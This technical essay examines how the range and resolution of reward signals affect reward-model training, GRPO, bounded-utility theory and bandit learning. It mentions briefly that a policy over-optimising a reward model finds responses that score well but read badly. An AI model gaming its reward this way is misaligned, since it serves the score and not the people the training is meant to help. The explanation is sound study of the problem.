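# Range and Resolution of Reward Signals in Reward Modelling

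## Rewards, their range and their resolution

Reinforcement learning assigns a number, called the reward signal, to what a system does and adjusts the system so that behaviour with high numbers becomes more frequent. For a chess program, the reward follows from the rules of the game, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. There are no such rules for scoring a clear summary or a tactful email, so developers of language models train a second network, called a reward model, to score responses in place of a human judge. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual process. Developers fine-tune a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between responses, fit a reward model to those preferences, and then train the language model on the reward model's scores. In that last step, the language model is called the "policy".

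A reward signal's range is the interval between the lowest and highest values it can take, and its resolution is the number of distinct levels within that range. A thumbs-up button runs from 0 to 1 and has two levels. A reward model's scores usually have no fixed limits, and they have so many levels that two different responses almost never tie.

### Learning scores from comparisons

Most reward models learn from relative judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes asking contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into all its possible pairs (six for four responses, 36 for nine) and trained the reward model to score the preferred response in each pair higher.

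The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A score difference of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and large differences give probabilities near 0 or 1. The score difference is the logarithm of the odds that a judge will prefer A. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the pairs. This loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the other and large when the order is wrong.

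Suppose a reward model scores four answers to the same prompt, giving A 2.1, B 1.4, C −0.6 and D −0.9. The formula predicts that judges will prefer A to B 67% of the time, B to C 88% of the time, and C to D 57% of the time.

A single ranking of A, B, C, D doesn't show that B and C lie much further apart in reward than C and D. Those distances are estimated from how often judges disagree. A gap of 0.3 between C and D, for example, means that judges prefer D about 43 times in 100. If every judge always preferred A to B, the loss on that pair would keep falling as the gap grew, so no finite gap would minimise it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated rewards converge to the true ones up to an additive constant. It also favours comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, because the estimate is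 unreliable where the preference is nearly certain.

### The free zero

Comparisons can't determine the additive constant, however many are collected. Adding 5 to all four scores gives 7.1, 6.4, 4.4 and 4.1, but the differences between them stay the same, and so do the predicted preferences. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted preference. Scores of 2.1 on one prompt and 1.4 on another are then weak evidence about which prompt got the better answer. Scores may be somewhat comparable across prompts because one network produces them all, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

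Developers have to choose the zero point by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses the standard choice, which makes the scores sum to zero; the four answers would then score 1.6, 0.9, −1.1 and −1.4. Ouyang and colleagues instead shifted their reward model's scores so that answers written by their own contractors averaged 0. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) added a penalty that pulls scores towards zero, because its reward model's scores fluctuated widely during training. Such a penalty also compresses the spread of the scores.

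Unlike adding a constant, multiplying the scores changes the predicted preferences. Multiplying the original scores by 10 keeps their order (21, 14, −6, −9) but raises the predicted preference for A over B from 67% to 99.9%. Bradley-Terry training therefore fixes the unit of the scores but not their zero point. This unit measures how reliably judges agree, not how much better one answer is. A corrected typo that everybody notices can produce a larger gap than a deep improvement that only some judges recognise.

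### From scores to a better policy

To train the policy, developers sample responses, score them, and raise the probability of those that did better than some baseline. The amount by which a response beats the baseline is its advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, takes the baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. For a group of G responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response i is

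$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The four example scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the advantages are 1.25, 0.70, −0.86 and −1.09. Training makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely, with the strongest push towards A.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that Ouyang and colleagues used, trains a separate network to predict the expected reward at each point in a response and uses that prediction as the baseline. GRPO omits this network, which is typically about as large as the policy, and uses the average of the rewards the group received as the baseline.

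Subtracting the group mean removes the arbitrary zero point, even if it differs between prompts. Shao and colleagues remark that the method suits reward models because both work by comparing answers to the same question. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the unit, so multiplying all four scores by 10 doesn't change the advantages.

The drawback is that dividing by the spread magnifies small differences until they carry as much weight as large ones. Four answers with scores of 0.21, 0.14, −0.06 and −0.09 would get exactly the same advantages as the original four, although a Bradley-Terry model would predict that judges can barely separate them. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a case where this does clear damage. They trained a toy model to state the probability that a yes-or-no question has the answer "yes", on 10,000 questions in 20 categories,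 each with its own true rate. Under GRPO the model gave the lowest available probability wherever the true rate was below one half and the highest wherever it was above. Its calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency) was 0.24, which fell to 0.002 without the division. Once the model leans towards "yes", its guesses receive widely different scores when the answer is "no" and similar scores when it is "yes", so dividing by the spread shrinks the penalty for a confident mistake.

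If developers drop the division, the advantages again depend on the unit of the scores. Multiplying the scores by 10 makes the advantages ten times as large, which makes the updates larger unless something else in the training rescales them.

The unit also matters whenever the reward competes with a fixed quantity. The usual competitor is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which developers add because a policy that chases high scores too far tends to find responses that score well and read badly. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The policy that maximises expected reward minus this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

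$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y) \cdot e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is the probability of response y under the starting model. Set β to 1 and suppose that A and B were equally likely at the start. With scores of 2.1 and 1.4, the best policy produces A about twice as often as B. With scores of 21 and 14 and the same β, it produces A about 1,100 times as often. The ranking is identical in both cases, yet one policy varies its answers and the other practically always gives the same one. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels.

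How often this applies depends on the set-up. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still use the KL penalty as of 2026. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations of training on automatically checkable answers set β to zero. Standard GRPO removes the reward's unit before applying the penalty, which it places outside the advantage. It still preserves the relative distances between rewards within a group. A gets a stronger push than B because 2.1 is further above the mean than 1.4.

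### Changing the range and the resolution

Developers often alter scores before the policy learns from them. Clipping sets every value beyond a limit to that limit. Squashing passes the scores through a smooth increasing function, such as the sigmoid, that flattens towards a limit. Quantisation (or discretisation) replaces each continuous value with one of a finite set of levels. Rounding to whole numbers is the simplest version.

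| Treatment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2.1 | 1.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Add 5 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Multiply by 10 | 21 | 14 | −6 | −9 |
| Clip to [−1, 1] | 1 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Squash with the sigmoid | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Round to whole numbers | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Clipping gives the top two answers the same reward, so GRPO assigns both an advantage of 0.99 and does not favor A. Rounding gives the bottom two the same reward. Squashing keeps all four rewards distinct but shrinks the gap between A and B from 0.7 to 0.09.

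Range and resolution are separate properties, but changing one can alter the effect of the other. Lambert lists rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 among the common aids to stable training. Rescaling the rewards for the four answers, with the worst at 0 and the best at 1, gives 1, 0.77, 0.10 and 0, so all four remain distinct. Rounding these values to whole numbers gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, which merges two pairs of answers, whereas the same rounding merged only one pair on the wider range.

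The arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry scores has more serious consequences when scores are rounded or clipped. Adding 0.2 to the original scores would not change the fit to any comparison data, but the rounded scores become 2, 2, 0 and −1, so A and B now tie and C and D no longer do. Adding 5 and then clipping to [−1, 1] gives all four answers a score of 1. A developer who clips or rounds raw Bradley-Terry scores is therefore using thresholds that the training data did not determine, and that may correspond to a different level of quality for each prompt.

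### Where distinctions disappear

The difference between two answers can be lost well before anybody clips a score, because the rater may not detect it. People have limited discrimination, meaning that they cannot reliably tell apart two values that lie too close together, and the same holds for a learner working from noisy data. On the example scores, two judges picked at random would agree about A against D in 91% of cases and about C against D in 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement presumably reflects different tastes rather than limited discrimination, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much.

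The label format can discard differences the rater noticed. A binary label records "A is better than D" exactly as it records "A is better than B", although the first gap is four times the second. Finer formats exist, but developers don't always use the extra detail they collect. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 asked annotators to choose among four strengths of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the comparisons marked with the weaker two. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic that used an eight-point scale but reduced it to a binary signal for training.

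The last place where resolution can be lost is the learner. A reward model fits its data imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the preferences of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. A gap as small as the one between C and D may be only an error of fit. The policy learns only from the differences that remain after any clipping or rounding, so it learns nothing from a group of answers whose rewards are all equal. It helps to know where the loss occurred because each kind needs a different remedy. Hiring more judges can average out the rater's noise, but it can't restore a preference strength that the form had no option for, and neither more judges nor a better form will separate two answers that the training code clips to the same value.

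Losing a distinction between rewards is not always harmful. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Discretizing Reward Models* that many prompts have several equally good answers, which a reward model with continuous scores ranks anyway. They assume that people can perceive only a limited number of differences in quality, and that each prompt has a best and a worst class of response. On their view, variation in reward helps training when it separates better answers from worse ones, but does harm when it separates equally good ones, because the policy will learn whatever incidental feature produced the gap. If responses A and B score 2.1 and 1.4, clipping them to the same reward helps when both are correct and differ only in style, but does harm when B contains an error that A avoids. The scores are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the difference should be kept.

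## The best reward function on a bounded scale

When a reward scale can't express every difference in quality, its designer has to choose which differences to show clearly. Economists have studied this choice to explain why people get used to good and bad fortune. In their models, evolution is the designer, a person is the learner, and felt pleasure, or "utility", is the reward. Evolution is a designer only in the sense that people whose feelings led them to better choices left more descendants, until their kind of utility function became the usual one.

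Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare this to a firm whose owner sees the profits but not the daily work. Because the manager knows the business better, the owner rewards results and leaves the methods to the manager. Similarly, an instinct can make fruit pleasant to eat, but it could not encode where the fruit is this week, which the forager knows.

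In Robson and Robalino's explanation, pleasure attaches to intermediate things such as food because directly rewarding the final goal, the number of children, would give too little information. Suppose option A leads to two children with probability 2/3 and to one otherwise, while option B leads to two with probability 1/3 and to one otherwise. A person who tries each once and keeps whichever led to more children, tossing a coin after a tie, will settle on B, the worse option, a third of the time. An inborn liking for A would prevent this error.

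### Two limits that matter only together

Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, assume that utility has a highest and a lowest value, because it comes from physical processes in the brain. They point to studies in which neurons in the pleasure centres fire faster under stronger electrical stimulation, but only up to a ceiling. They also assume that people have a limited ability to tell utilities apart.

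Neither bounded utility nor limited discrimination is a problem on its own. Dividing outcomes between 0 and 1,000 by 1,000 fits them on a scale from 0 to 1, and a person with perfect discrimination would still prefer 0.501 to 0.500. If discrimination is limited but utility is unbounded, the utility function could be made steep enough for any gap to become noticeable.

When utility is bounded and people can't perceive small differences in it, a utility function that is steeper in one place must be flatter elsewhere. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and a person can't tell apart utilities that differ by 0.05 or less. If utility rises in a straight line over outcomes from 0 to 1,000, the person can't detect differences of 50 or less. If all the choices this season lie between 400 and 500, a utility function that rises only over that range lets the person detect any difference above 5 within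 it. However, all outcomes below 400 then feel the same, as do all those above 500. Robson and Robalino compare this to a voltmeter, which gives no useful reading if its user selects the wrong range.

### Where to put the thresholds

Arthur Robson's 2001 model turns this into a problem with an exact answer. *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) describes and extends the model. A person chooses between two options whose values, between 0 and 1, are drawn independently from the same distribution, with density $f$ and cumulative distribution $F$. Thresholds divide the range into intervals, and the person perceives only which interval each option falls in. Utility rises one level at each threshold. The person chooses the better option when the two fall in different intervals and tosses a coin when they fall in the same one.

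With a single threshold at $x$, a mistake is possible only if both options lie on the same side, so

$$P(\text{error}) = \tfrac{1}{2}F(x)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1-F(x)\bigr)^2$$

This is smallest when $F(x) = 1/2$, so the best threshold is the median of the opportunities, where the person errs a quarter of the time.

The error rate counts a trivial mistake as heavily as a serious one. Netzer's analysis of 2009 minimises the expected loss instead, meaning the average value that a person gives up by choosing the worse option. Moving the threshold up slightly makes options at $x$ indistinguishable from those below it but separates them from those above. The loss $L$ changes at the rate

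$$\frac{dL}{dx} = f(x)\left[\int_0^x (x-y)f(y)\,dy - \int_x^1 (y-x)f(y)\,dy\right] = f(x)\,(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the distribution. The loss falls until the threshold reaches the mean and rises after that.

Under the density $f(x) = 2x$, good opportunities are more common than bad ones. Since $F(x) = x^2$, the median is $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.707$, while the mean is $\int_0^1 2x^2\,dx \approx 0.667$. The threshold at the mean is lower because poor options are spread over a wider interval, so confusing two of them, though rarer, can lose more. The difference in expected loss is small, with 0.0346 for the threshold at the mean and 0.0357 for the threshold at the median. A person with no threshold who always tosses a coin has an expected loss of 0.133, so one well-placed threshold removes about three quarters of the loss.

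With many thresholds, the question becomes how densely to pack them. Suppose they make $m$ intervals, and let $k(x)$ be the density of thresholds, scaled so that it integrates to 1. Intervals near $x$ then have width $w \approx 1/(m\,k(x))$, and both options land in a given one with probability $(f(x)w)^2$. Half of these cases lead to an error. Two random points in an interval of width $w$ are $w/3$ apart on average, so the coin toss costs $w/6$. Adding up over all the intervals gives

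$$P(\text{error}) \approx \frac{1}{2m}\int \frac{f(x)^2}{k(x)}\,dx, \qquad L \approx \frac{1}{6m^2}\int \frac{f(x)^2}{k(x)^2}\,dx$$

In the best arrangement, an extra threshold would help equally wherever it was added. For the error rate, this requires $f^2/k^2$ to be constant, so $k$ is proportional to $f$. For the loss, it requires $f^2/k^3$ to be constant, so $k$ is proportional to $f^{2/3}$. Under both criteria, thresholds should be denser where opportunities are more common. This effect is weaker for the loss, which counts the size of mistakes, because the wide intervals in sparse regions allow large mistakes.

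For the density $2x$ and a large number of thresholds, the arrangements compare as follows.

| Placement of thresholds | Share of thresholds below 0.5 | Error rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 50% | 33% above the minimum | 54% above the minimum |
| Proportional to $f$ | 25% | minimum | 16% above the minimum |
| Proportional to $f^{2/3}$ | 31% | 3% above the minimum | minimum |

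With spacing in proportion to $f$, in the limit the utility of an outcome is $F(x)$, the outcome's percentile rank among the opportunities the person meets.

Both arrangements require a way to move the thresholds into position. Robson and colleagues propose a rule that requires no knowledge of the outcome distribution. Whenever an outcome lands between two thresholds, both move a small step towards each other. Intervals that receive more outcomes shrink and the others grow until outcomes land in all of them equally often, which gives the lowest error rate. To reduce expected loss, each threshold instead moves with a probability equal to the square root of the interval's width. With many thresholds, this comes close to the optimum. With larger steps, the thresholds adapt faster but settle less precisely.

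Under the simpler rule, average utility always returns to one half, because percentile ranks average one half in any distribution. A lasting improvement in someone's circumstances therefore raises average utility only until the thresholds adjust. In one simulation, the distribution shifted sharply upwards after 20,000 periods. An outcome near 0.5 had a utility of about 0.5 before the shift and the lowest possible utility afterwards. The average reward is therefore a poor measure of how well things are going, and rewards from before and after the adjustment can't be safely compared, just as Bradley-Terry scores can't be safely compared across prompts.

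Adaptation also creates a preference for growth. If opportunities keep improving, the thresholds lag behind and outcomes keep exceeding them. Robson and colleagues show that a rising sequence of rewards can produce higher average utility than a falling sequence that is plainly better. Robson and Robalino suggest that this partly explains why wages rise with time at a firm, even in jobs such as driving intercity buses, where long service seems to add little skill.

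### A single step

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, start from the same two limits but reach a more extreme answer. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. A person sees the state of the world and chooses an action. The output, such as the amount of fruit collected, is the action's expected output plus luck, which follows a single-peaked distribution such as the bell curve.
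2. Happiness depends on the output and not on the action, and it never falls as output rises.
3. Happiness lies between 0 and 1 and costs nothing to produce within those limits.
4. The person knows the odds of each output under each action and ranks actions by expected happiness. Actions within a small distance ε of the best seem equally good, and the person picks among them at random.
5. Selection favours the happiness function that leads to the highest average output.

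The best happiness function is then the one that leaves the fewest inferior actions in the set that seems equally good. Let $f_{\text{best}}$ be the density of output under the best action and $f_{\text{worst}}$ the density under the worst action still in the set. The function $V$ must make these two feel as different as possible, so it must maximise

$$\int V(y)\,\bigl[f_{\text{best}}(y) - f_{\text{worst}}(y)\bigr]\,dy$$

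Happiness, $V$, should be as high as the limits allow where the bracket is positive and as low as they allow where it is negative. The two densities cross only once, so $V$ is 0 below the crossing point and 1 above it. As ε shrinks towards zero, this point approaches the expected output of the best action.

Suppose that the best action yields 10 baskets of fruit on average, a slightly worse one yields 9, and luck varies each yield with a standard deviation of 2 baskets. A straight-line reward from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 20 baskets gives the two actions expected rewards of 0.50 and 0.45. A reward that steps from 0 to 1 at 10 baskets gives them 0.50 and 0.31, a difference nearly four times as large. If ε is 0.05, every action averaging 9 baskets or more seems as good as the best under the straight line, but with the step, only actions averaging about 9.75 or more do.

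Such a coarse reward can guide fine choices because outcomes depend partly on luck. A single outcome earns either 0 or 1, but the probability of earning 1 changes smoothly with the quality of the action. The premises allow a continuous scale of happiness, but the optimal function uses only two levels. Low resolution can therefore be optimal rather than a compromise made for convenience.

In the threshold model, the best reward function's steepness is spread over the whole distribution because the options are random draws, and a person may have to compare two poor ones. In Rayo and Becker's model, the person has every action available and only needs to distinguish the best from its close rivals, so the function's steepness can all be concentrated at one point.

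### A reference point that moves

If a person's prospects change, a fixed step soon ends up in the wrong place. Rayo and Becker let happiness depend on any simple information that predicts output, such as the weather, so the step moves to the output expected from the best action given that information. Habits and comparison with others follow from this.

If a person's luck persists, this year's output is last year's plus a new shock. Once the person is choosing well, last year's output is the best prediction for this year, so it becomes the reference point, and happiness depends on doing better than last year. If instead a shock such as a drought hits everybody equally, the average output of the person's peers shows how large it was, and that average becomes the reference point. Rayo and Becker compare this to pay schemes that reward performance relative to colleagues, although contests between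 agents also have strategic effects.

In this model, when both kinds of shock are present, the reference point is the person's own output last year plus the change in the peer average. If someone produced 50 last year and the peer average has since risen from 60 to 63, they need to produce more than 53 to be happy. If the peer average then stays at 63, the person gets used to their peers' success, as they do to their own, and the peers' lead stops affecting their happiness.

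A moving standard could tempt a person to underperform this year so that next year's standard is lower. Rayo and Becker show that this benefits someone who cares about future happiness only if the weights the standard places on past outputs, each discounted for delay, sum to more than one. With the one-year habit just described and any discounting, the sum doesn't exceed one. The temptation disappears if the standard depends on the underlying luck, inferred from past effort and output, because slacking then can't lower the standard.

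### Two choices in a row

Robson and Samuelson extend the model to a person who makes a choice in each of two periods, such as moving to California and then deciding how to live there. Success in the first period carries over into the second. Only the total across both periods matters for evolution, so both utility functions depend on that total. The second function can also depend on the outcome of the first period.

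Suppose that each of two periods yields 10 on average under the best choice, whatever happened before. The utility function for the first choice should then have its step at a total of 20. If luck raises the first result to 15, the best second choice will bring the total to 25 on average. A step at 20 would now reward almost anything the person does, so the second utility function has its step at 25. A final total of 23 then counts as a success by the utility that guided the first choice, but as a failure by the utility that the person ends up feeling.

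Psychologists distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which is felt afterwards. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan and California reported similar satisfaction with life, although those in Michigan expected Californians to be happier. They regarded this expectation as a mistake that leads to bad decisions. In Robson and Samuelson's model the mistake is useful, because a person who foresaw the adjustment in utility would take it into account in the first choice, which would distort the incentives for that choice. This implies that a designer can safely recalibrate a reward between stages only if the learner doesn't optimise across the recalibration.

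### When the step is in the wrong place

The step's advantage depends on the designer knowing how good the learner's best options are. In the fruit example, the difference in expected reward between the two actions shrinks quickly as the step moves away from 10.

| Reward | Action averaging 10 | Action averaging 9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step at 10 | 0.500 | 0.309 | 0.191 |
| Step at 12 | 0.159 | 0.067 | 0.092 |
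| Step at 14 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| Step at 16 | 0.0013 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Straight line from 0 to 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

A straight line detects small differences better than a step does if the designer misplaces the step by more than about 3.3 baskets, or 1.7 standard deviations of luck. When luck varies less, a well-placed step detects differences better, but the designer has less room for error in placing it.

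The threshold model degrades more gently. Nine thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 are ideal when all values are equally likely. If the distribution then changes to $F(x) = x^5$, the shift in Robson and colleagues' simulation, the error rate becomes 13.7%, compared with 5% for nine thresholds well placed for the new distribution. This is a substantial loss, but the model can still tell most pairs of values apart.

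A designer who knows that prospects vary, but can't make the reward depend on them, should use more than one step. Suppose the best action yields 10 in some places and 30 in others, with the same luck as before. With a single step at 10, a person in a rich place can't tell an action averaging 14 from one averaging 30. With half-steps at 10 and 30, a person in either place can't tell the best action from those within about 0.5 of it. A perfectly placed full step would halve that margin to 0.25, but only in one of the two places. Uncertainty about the learner's prospects is therefore a reason for more levels. A mild version of this problem arises in Robson and Samuelson's model when the second-period reward can't depend directly on the first action. Their result sets utility at 0 below one boundary and at 1 above another, but doesn't determine its shape in between. The two boundaries meet as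 errors in the first choice vanish.

The premise that the person already knows the odds for every action matters even more. Actions averaging 2 and 4 baskets both have almost no chance of passing a step at 10, so they seem equally worthless. This does no harm to Rayo and Becker's person, who would discard both. But a novice who has discovered only those two actions would be rewarded about once in 740 attempts at the better one, and would have almost nothing to learn from. A policy trained by trial and error is in a similar position to the novice.

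In Rayo and Becker's model, an agent can tell two actions apart only if their happiness differs by more than a fixed amount, ε. A learner that averages sampled rewards instead makes errors that grow with the spread of those rewards. The step increases the differences between actions, but it also increases the spread. Near the best action, its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the straight line. Separating two nearly optimal actions then takes about 1.57 times as many samples with the step as with the straight line. The case for a step is therefore strong when the reward channel is coarse, but much weaker when the learner's main problem is too little data.

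Finally, strong feelings may carry a penalty even within the limits. In an appendix, Rayo and Becker replace the bounds with a penalty proportional to the $n$-th power of the distance from a neutral level of happiness. With normally distributed luck, the best function is a straight line for $n = 2$. For larger $n$ it is S-shaped, steepest at the reference point and flatter on both sides, and it approaches the step function as $n$ grows. Squashing a learned reward around a reference score produces a similar shape.

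### Capped rewards in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have approached the same problem by designing rewards that speed up training. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a teacher who knows a good target policy and watches the learner's current one. In each round, the teacher chooses the reward function that would most improve the learner's policy in its next update. They derive a measure of this improvement from a single gradient step. In its simplest form, for a learner that currently chooses all actions equally often, the measure in each state is proportional to

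$$\sum_a \bigl(A(a)-\bar{A}\bigr)\bigl(R(a)-\bar{R}\bigr)$$

where $A(a)$ is the true advantage of action $a$ under the target policy, $R(a)$ is its designed reward, and the bars denote averages over the actions.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) analyses this measure when the only restriction is that every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The measure is linear in the rewards, so raising the reward of an above-average action or lowering the reward of a below-average one always increases it. The best reward function therefore sets every reward that affects the measure to one of the two limits. The reasoning matches Rayo and Becker's, with above-average and below-average actions in place of likely and unlikely outputs.

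The two levels can still convey a full ranking over several rounds. Take four actions with true advantages of 0, −1, −4 and −7. Their average is −3, so the first two receive $R_{\max}$ and the other two $-R_{\max}$. A learner that takes the actions with the highest immediate reward then divides its choices between the first two. Their average is −0.5, so in the next round only the best action receives $R_{\max}$, provided the teacher keeps the discarded actions at $-R_{\max}$. The threshold rises as the learner improves, as the reference point does in the theory of happiness. Devidze proves that such a learner reaches the target policy in a number of rounds at most proportional to the number of actions.

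Devidze also tested adaptive rewards in two small navigation tasks. In one, the learner had to cross a grid of four rooms, and the original reward was 10 for a single action at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The adaptive rewards led to much faster learning than the original reward or a fixed designed reward. The advantage was larger when learners started with different bad habits at the doorways. These experiments added further restrictions, such as giving whole blocks of cells the same reward, so they are more direct evidence for adaptation than for extreme values. The method also requires a teacher who already has a good policy, which developers lack when they train a language model beyond the examples they can write.

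In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) design a reward once, before training starts, to maximise the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. A learner whose estimate of each action's value is off by less than half the gap will still rank the best action first. Multiplying all rewards by ten would also multiply the gap by ten, so maximising it makes sense only if rewards are limited to a fixed range, which they set at −1 to 1. A linear program then finds the rewards that maximise the smallest margin, across all states, between the value of the target action and that of any other action. The same margin must hold for a learner that discounts the future more heavily, so that it can recognise good actions without looking far ahead.

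One test is a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end. Rewarding only the goal, with 1 there and 0 elsewhere, gives an action gap of 0.0024, because discounting shrinks the value of a distant goal. Giving −1 for every step and 0 at the goal raises the gap to 0.0485. The linear program uses both limits of the reward range, with 1 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, and raises the gap to 0.0509. The step penalty and the combined reward led to faster learning than the goal reward.

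The best values are not always extreme. On a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, the program returned rewards of −0.02 per step, 0.61 at the goal and −1 for the lava. With these rewards, the learner's preferred action was correct in 88,364 of 100,000 steps, compared with 83,666 for the grid's usual rewards of −0.04, 1 and −1. Devidze's simplified learner uses only the immediate reward, so each reward can be set to its limit independently. On the grid, a reward in one state changes the value of actions in every state that leads to it. A larger goal reward might widen the gap in one place and narrow it in another, so an intermediate value can be the best compromise.

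The limited range also matters when every state of the chain gets its own reward. A reward that climbed steadily from −1 to 1 over 60 states would rise by only about 0.03 per state. The linear program's solution instead drops and climbs repeatedly, which allows larger increases from one state to the next. Its intermediate rewards are negative so that the learner wouldn't gain more by collecting them than by reaching the goal. Learning was much slower with another reward function that also gave every state its own value but had an action gap near zero.

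## How many bits of reward a learner needs

A reward with only two levels can work very well when its designer knows how good the best option is. Often nobody knows this in advance, and the learner has to find the best option by trial. The standard model of this task is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round the learner pulls one of several arms and receives a random reward from that arm's fixed distribution, which the learner doesn't know. Regret is the total expected reward the learner loses by not always pulling the best arm. If the best arm gives an average reward of 0.6 and another gives 0.5, each pull of the second adds 0.1 to the regret. A good algorithm pulls inferior arms less and less often, so its regret grows ever more slowly.

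Most work on bandits assumes that the learner sees each reward exactly. In *Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication*, Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2021) consider learners that receive rewards over a weak wireless link, for example from tiny robots or wearable sensors, where every bit uses power. They ask how few bits per reward the learner can receive before its regret increases.

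### Rounding to one bit

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and λ and the learner receives one bit per pull. Fixed rounding sends λ if the reward is above λ/2 and 0 otherwise. If λ = 1, an arm that always gives 0.6 and an arm that always gives 0.9 are both rounded to 1. The learner cannot tell them apart however often it pulls them, so its regret may grow at a constant rate. Fixed rounding can also reverse the order of two arms. An arm that gives 1 on 80% of pulls and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.8 before and after rounding, so it looks worse than the arm that always gives 0.6, whose mean rises to 1.

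Stochastic rounding instead sends λ with probability r/λ, where r is the reward, and 0 otherwise. The expected value is λ · (r/λ) = r, so the message is right on average. This is a form of dithering, because it is equivalent to comparing the reward with a threshold drawn at random between 0 and λ. (Noise that developers add to discrete rewards in language-model training comes after the rounding, so it can break ties but can't restore the original values.) A thumbs-up button would work like stochastic rounding if users' standards were spread evenly over the whole scale, and like fixed rounding if all users had the same standard.

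The price is extra noise. For an arm with mean reward μ, the value X that the learner receives is λ with probability μ/λ and 0 otherwise. Therefore

$$E[X^2] = \lambda^2 \cdot \frac{\mu}{\lambda} = \lambda\mu, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(X) = \lambda\mu - \mu^2 = \mu(\lambda - \mu)$$

The spread of the original rewards doesn't appear in this formula. For example, an arm whose reward is always λ/2 has no variance before rounding and the largest possible variance afterwards.

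An arm with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a variance of 0.01. One-bit rounding on [0, 1] raises the variance to 0.25, a 25-fold increase. On [0, 10], it raises the variance to 0.5 × 9.5 = 4.75, a 475-fold increase, although the rewards are the same. To estimate the mean with a standard error of 0.01, a learner needs 100 exact rewards, 2,500 bits on [0, 1], or 47,500 bits on [0, 10].

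In the fruit example, where luck has the same standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1, a well-placed step needed only 1.57 times as many samples as a straight line. Stochastic rounding also produces one bit per sample but needs 25 times as many, because it adds noise without enlarging the difference between the actions. But it works wherever the actions lie on the scale.

With more than two levels, stochastic rounding chooses between the levels on either side of the reward. If the levels are Δ apart, this adds at most Δ²/4 to the variance. To guarantee that rounding adds no more than the original variance of 0.01, the levels can be at most 0.2 apart. That takes 6 levels (3 bits) on [0, 1] and 51 levels (6 bits) on [0, 10]. For the same precision, a scale ten times as wide needs about ten times as many levels, or about 3.3 more bits.

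### Guarantees on narrow and wide ranges

Many of the theorems concern upper confidence bound algorithms, which add an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average reward so far and pull the arm with the highest total. In the common version, UCB1, the bonus after $t$ rounds for an arm with $s$ pulls is $\sqrt{2\log(t)/s}$, so the learner returns to arms it has rarely tried.

For rewards on [0, 1], Hanna and colleagues find that one-bit stochastic rounding leaves UCB1's regret guarantee the same up to a constant factor. They assume the rewards have a variance near 1/4, the largest possible on this range, in which case rounding adds hardly any noise. For an arm with a standard deviation of 0.1, rounding can still increase the variance 25-fold. This does little harm to UCB1 because its exploration bonus ignores variance, so it doesn't take advantage of steady rewards even without rounding. Rounding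 would do more harm to an algorithm that explores less when rewards are steady.

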